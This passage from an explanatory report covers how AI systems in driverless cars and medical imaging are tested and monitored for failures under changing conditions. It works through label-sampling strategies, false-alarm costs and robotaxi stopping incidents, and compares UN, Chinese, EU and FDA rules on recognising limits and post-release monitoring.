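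Results in simulated and real weather agreed for glare but not for rain. The camera system failed in both artificial and real glare. It completed the route with artificial raindrops even at the highest strength, but failed all three runs with real drops on the windscreen. The real-weather runs covered a longer stretch of the street, so the comparison isn't exact.

Artificial damage was more useful for training. After retraining on damaged images, the camera system completed all 12 runs with glare, raindrops, mud or a wet road, up from one. The training and the tests used the same street, which may have helped.

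Both studies tested models rather than their monitors, but self-assessment can have the same problem. MOVAL did much worse on brain scans from new scanners than on artificially altered ones. Tests with artificial faults are good for finding a monitor's weaknesses, but passing them is poor evidence of how many real failures the monitor will catch.

### Where to spend labels

Testing the self-check on real cases removes any doubt about whether the cases are realistic, but someone has to label them. Suppose the hospital in the base-rate example can check 500 of its 100,000 cases. It should expect to find an average of 0.5 errors if it picks at random from all cases, and about nine if it picks at random from those that set off an alarm.

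The targeted audit is much better for finding faults to fix. But it gives a biased estimate of the error rate, because 1.8% of the flagged cases are wrong compared with 0.1% of all cases. It also gives no information about errors the monitor missed.

To find missed errors, the hospital has to check cases without an alarm, and a small sample proves little. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can only be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such cases are wrong. There could still be about 950 missed errors alongside the 90 caught, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 9%. A sensible plan is to check many alarms and a smaller random share of the other cases, then weight the results to account for how likely each case was to be picked.

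*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to use labels, called PORTAL. For each batch of cases, PORTAL chooses between several versions of a classifier, such as the original and one that adjusts itself to the statistics of the new images. One label shows which versions got that case right, so PORTAL requests labels only for cases where the versions disagree. It stops when the remaining labels couldn't change the choice, or when the likely gain is too small to justify another label.

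In one test, images arrived grouped by category, which disrupted the self-adjusting version. Its accuracy fell to 22.6%, while the original reached 50.9% and PORTAL 51.3%. On a set of corrupted photographs, PORTAL was about as accurate as a simpler selection method and used 612 labels instead of 7,065. But always using one adjusted version did slightly better on those photographs and required no labels. PORTAL also needs its labels before it selects a version, so it can't use biopsies that take days.

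The work includes a warning about targeted sampling. Suppose the better of two versions is ahead by Δ, but the way of choosing cases shifts the measured lead by b. With m labels, the chance of choosing the worse version is

Φ(−√m · (Δ + b) / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single case and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Let Δ be 4 points and σ 50. With random sampling, b is 0, and the chance of a wrong choice falls from 21% with 100 labels to almost zero with 2,500. If the sampling favours the worse version by 6 points, the chance rises from 66% to 98%. More labels then only make the hospital surer of the wrong answer.

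A poor confidence score also increases the number of labels needed for certification. *ShiftGuard* tested whether a small labelled sample could certify that the error rate among accepted images was below a target. If a score lets more mistakes through, the upper limit on the error rate is higher, and with a small sample it may stay above the target. Distance-based scores failed certification for this reason when labels were scarce.

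### Too many alarms, too many stops

Each false alarm also takes somebody's time. If a doctor spent two minutes on each of the 5,085 alarms, that would take about 170 hours, or nearly two hours for every real error. People who get that many alarms may start to dismiss them, as happens with repeated sepsis alerts.

A less sensitive monitor can then help staff find more errors. Suppose, using invented response rates, that staff examine only half of the 5,085 alarms properly and so find 45 of the 90 real errors. A stricter threshold might flag 70 errors and 1% of correct cases, for a total of 1,069 alarms. If staff examined 90% of those properly, they would find 63 errors.

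A false alarm may make a driverless car stop, and a stopped car can endanger others. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stood across a road in Austin, Texas, and briefly blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). The report doesn't explain why the car had stopped, so this may not have been a false alarm. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers.

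The number of stops also grows with the fleet. If each car makes one needless stop per 1,000 hours, 1,000 cars on the road will average one an hour. Many cars may also stop at the same time. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stood still at dark junctions and some blocked emergency vehicles, according to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this danger, because other traffic can usually get around a single stopped car.

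## What do regulators and standards require?

Rules about the reliability of AI systems may require the system to recognise its own limits while it runs, the manufacturer to monitor the system's performance after release, or someone to tell users how uncertain its outputs are. The table shows which of these three duties each main document imposes.

| Document | Recognise limits in use | Monitor after release | Inform users | Legal force |
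|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Yes, partly by implication | Yes | About activation and handover | Expected from the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (automated driving) | Same | Same | Same | Only through national law |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Not expressly | Yes | Yes | From August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
| FDA request for comment (medical devices) | No | No | No | None |

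### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two rules share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do so, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, in January 2027, though a country can still opt out. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected that date, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for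 driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country is expected to start the process of putting some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that can't do so must explain why in writing.

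Under the January draft of the global regulation, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology. A car that misses a pedestrian would fail this requirement, but the quoted words don't require the car to recognize its error.

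The duty to recognise limits comes mainly from the rules about leaving the operational design domain, since a car can respond to leaving only if it detects that it has left. Manufacturers must describe that domain, including its roads, weather and lighting. AUTOCRYPT explains that systems relying on a person in the car to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which summarises a proposal from the engineering body SAE, adds that systems must aim for a safe stop after leaving the domain, whether or not they rely on such a person.

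A car can easily notice the limit of its operating domain if that limit is a line on a map, but this is much harder if the limit is fog. Even a car that always notices the limit may fail inside its domain, as Salvi and colleagues' camera detector often did.

The rules also cover failures of the system itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes a late amendment on how a system responds to such failures, with options that include fallback operation, redundancy, a diversity of systems, and switching off some automated functions. A manufacturer might therefore comply by adding a second kind of sensor instead of a learned monitor.

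According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN text specifies when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how. The proposed guidance expects the car to stop fully and apply its parking brake. "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than the usual "minimal", a term Koopman criticised after the Cruise crash. But the manufacturer still has to work out how the car should decide whether it is safe to move, which Cruise got wrong.

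### What manufacturers have to report

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the rules require it. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), SAE points out that this item doesn't cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A driverless car that stops across a road and blocks an ambulance may therefore not count as a failure under this item. Cruise's collision would presumably have been reportable as a crash.

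Another proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would treat degraded performance as a reportable risk when particular events trigger it, and would delete a reference to reduced safety margins. The regulator might then never learn that a detector had slowly begun to miss more pedestrians, if no incident occurred. This wording is only a proposal for the guidance document, which explains the rules and adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

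Manufacturers face the strongest demand for evidence before release, when they have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety cases, audited safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. If a manufacturer's argument depends on the car detecting glare, the authorities can ask for proof that it does, and Sidley notes that they may demand more tests. But two authorities could accept very different amounts of evidence for the same monitor.

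The text will change. A work plan published by GlobalAutoRegs foresees at least two more rounds of amendments to both rules.

### National rules for vehicles

China specifies in more detail than the UN what a car must do if its user doesn't take over. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. The car still has to judge which case applies.

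*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, it specifies which data from in-use vehicles manufacturers must report to the approval authorities.

A separate UN regulation, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems, which, like Tesla's FSD, need a supervising driver. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025) stresses that the driver remains responsible for the car. The regulation's introduction, also on EUR-Lex, acknowledges that such a system may not recognise some conditions. The driver is therefore the legal safeguard against glare that the car doesn't detect, which is close to Tesla's position in the US investigation.

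The United States has no binding federal standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new guidance, which wouldn't bind manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases, data monitoring and behaviour after a crash among the possible chapters. Comments are open until July 2027.

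NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA (2026) has applied to continue collecting these reports for three years, with lighter requirements that focus on safety-critical information. It can also investigate defects, as it is doing with Tesla. NHTSA mostly uses both powers after something has gone wrong.

### Failures without a fault

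Engineering standards fill in some details that the laws leave out. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a manufacturer can use them to support its safety case.

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. Its introduction (ISO, 2022) describes systems that rely on sensing their surroundings and can behave dangerously "despite these systems being free from the faults" covered by ISO 26262. The Cruise taxi also had no identified malfunction.

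ISO 21448 calls for engineers to look for conditions that expose weaknesses in a driving system, reduce the resulting risk, and keep looking for unknown conditions, including after release. Possible measures include an onboard check for glare and limits on where the car drives.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of safety engineering to AI components in vehicles and includes measures for their operation. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Another ISO document, which the British standards body BSI previews in *Road vehicles*, gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of automated driving before and after deployment. The guidance exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out.

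### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has clearly described the problem of changing conditions but has not yet made addressing it a requirement. In September 2025 it published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. It wrote that developers evaluate many devices mainly on old data or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It listed changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure as possible causes of worse performance.

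The agency asked what hospitals and manufacturers measure, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. It was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. That would exclude many of the label-free estimates described earlier, because researchers have tested them only on archived data. The request is "for discussion purposes only" and doesn't propose policy changes.

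FDA scientists also do research on monitoring. Some of their work combines detectors for out-of-distribution medical images with control charts, a method from factory quality control. A common type of chart keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + today's score − allowance).

Suppose the score measures how unusual a day's scans are and normally averages 1.0. With an allowance of 1.1, the total stays near zero on ordinary days, and the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.5. If a new scanner raises the average to 1.25, which is 0.15 above the allowance, the total grows by 0.15 a day and passes 0.5 on the fourth day. The chart can therefore detect a small, lasting change in the inputs that no single day's score would reveal.

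A manufacturer that detects a decline in its model's performance may want to retrain it. Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each. This makes it easier to respond to a decline, but the manufacturer still needs a way to detect one.

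US law requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. But errors that give no sign of failure are rarely reported. If a model gives a patient with early cancer a low risk score, the diagnosis may come a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the software.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts heavier duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices if the device needs an outside body to assess it before sale. Four articles matter most here:

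- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance throughout the system's life.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers monitor the system and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it.
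- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically" after release.

None of these rules expressly requires an AI system to estimate its own reliability. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest because it requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance, which they can't do if a model's wrong scores look like its right ones. A working confidence signal could help meet that requirement, but so could regular audits against confirmed diagnoses. Article 13 is also weaker than it may appear, because a manual can warn that accuracy is lower on images from certain cameras without telling a doctor how reliable the model is on the image on the screen.

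These duties don't yet apply to medical devices because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stand-alone group includes some systems for triaging emergency patients. Until the new dates, hospitals and patients have to rely on the EU's existing law on medical devices, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

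The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that authorities will presume a provider that follows the official standards has met the corresponding duties. Those standards will therefore largely determine what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and what evidence is enough. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

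Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. This exemption is awkward because an old model could get worse and still stay outside the Act, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Kopanitsa's four hospital systems lost accuracy or calibration even though nobody changed them.

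The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to vehicles, which are mostly regulated under their own approval law. But the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

### Why the two sectors differ

Driving rules require more of the machine than medical rules do, because a driverless car has no supervisor who can react in time. Medical rules assume that a professional will check the output before it affects the patient, and they aim to give that person enough information to judge it. That assumption is more accurate for a radiologist who reads every scan than for a ward team that sees only the alerts.

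A duty to report incidents can reveal at least some of a car's worst failures, because crashes are hard to miss. Medical errors often go unnoticed, so Article 72's duty to actively collect data suits medicine better than incident reporting does.

### Should the law require intrinsic measures?

Supporters of a mandate can argue that, without one, a manufacturer can write a persuasive safety case for a monitor that fails in real fog, and its customers may find out only from crashes. If every system had to record a reliability signal, investigators could check whether the signal changed before each failure. The UN rules already require cars to store safety-related data, so requiring them to record when they recognised poor visibility would be a small addition. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for much of this information by letter.

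Regulators have at least started to look at how AI models can judge their own reliability. In March 2026, China sent a UN working group papers on the uncertainty of object detectors and on measuring risk while a car is driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

Industry groups prefer rules that let companies choose the technology. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, praises the UN framework for focusing on outcomes. Suppliers have a commercial interest in that freedom, but the association of US vehicle administrators, which has no products to sell, also favoured performance-based requirements in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA, 2026).

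The technical evidence supports leaving the choice of method open. A rule requiring Mahalanobis distance or average confidence would have mandated a method that failed badly in some of the tests described earlier. But if a rule required only "a confidence score", developers could easily comply with a useless number. Any mandated alarm would also need a limit on false alarms.

A regulator can prescribe a test instead of a technique. For example, a rule could require a car to warn its driver within one second of visibility falling below 100 metres. The manufacturer could use the camera image, a fog sensor or radar, and testers could time the warning with their own instruments. The rule would cover one known danger, and a car that passed on a foggy test track might still fail in real dust. It also wouldn't help when a car misses a pedestrian on a clear day, because no monitor detects such misses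 reliably enough to set a useful pass mark.

In medicine, a better first rule would require doctors to label a random sample of cases. If a model were about 80% accurate, 300 cases a year would let a hospital estimate that accuracy to within about 4.5 percentage points, whatever kind of shift had occurred. The hospital could also check any confidence score against the same diagnoses. Labelling would take doctors' time, and some diagnoses would need extra cases because 300 would include very few examples of a rare disease, but the sample would provide evidence that no intrinsic measure can supply by itself.

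Approval under any of these rules is limited evidence that a system works. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN regulations the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. It also warns that drivers may trust the systems too much.
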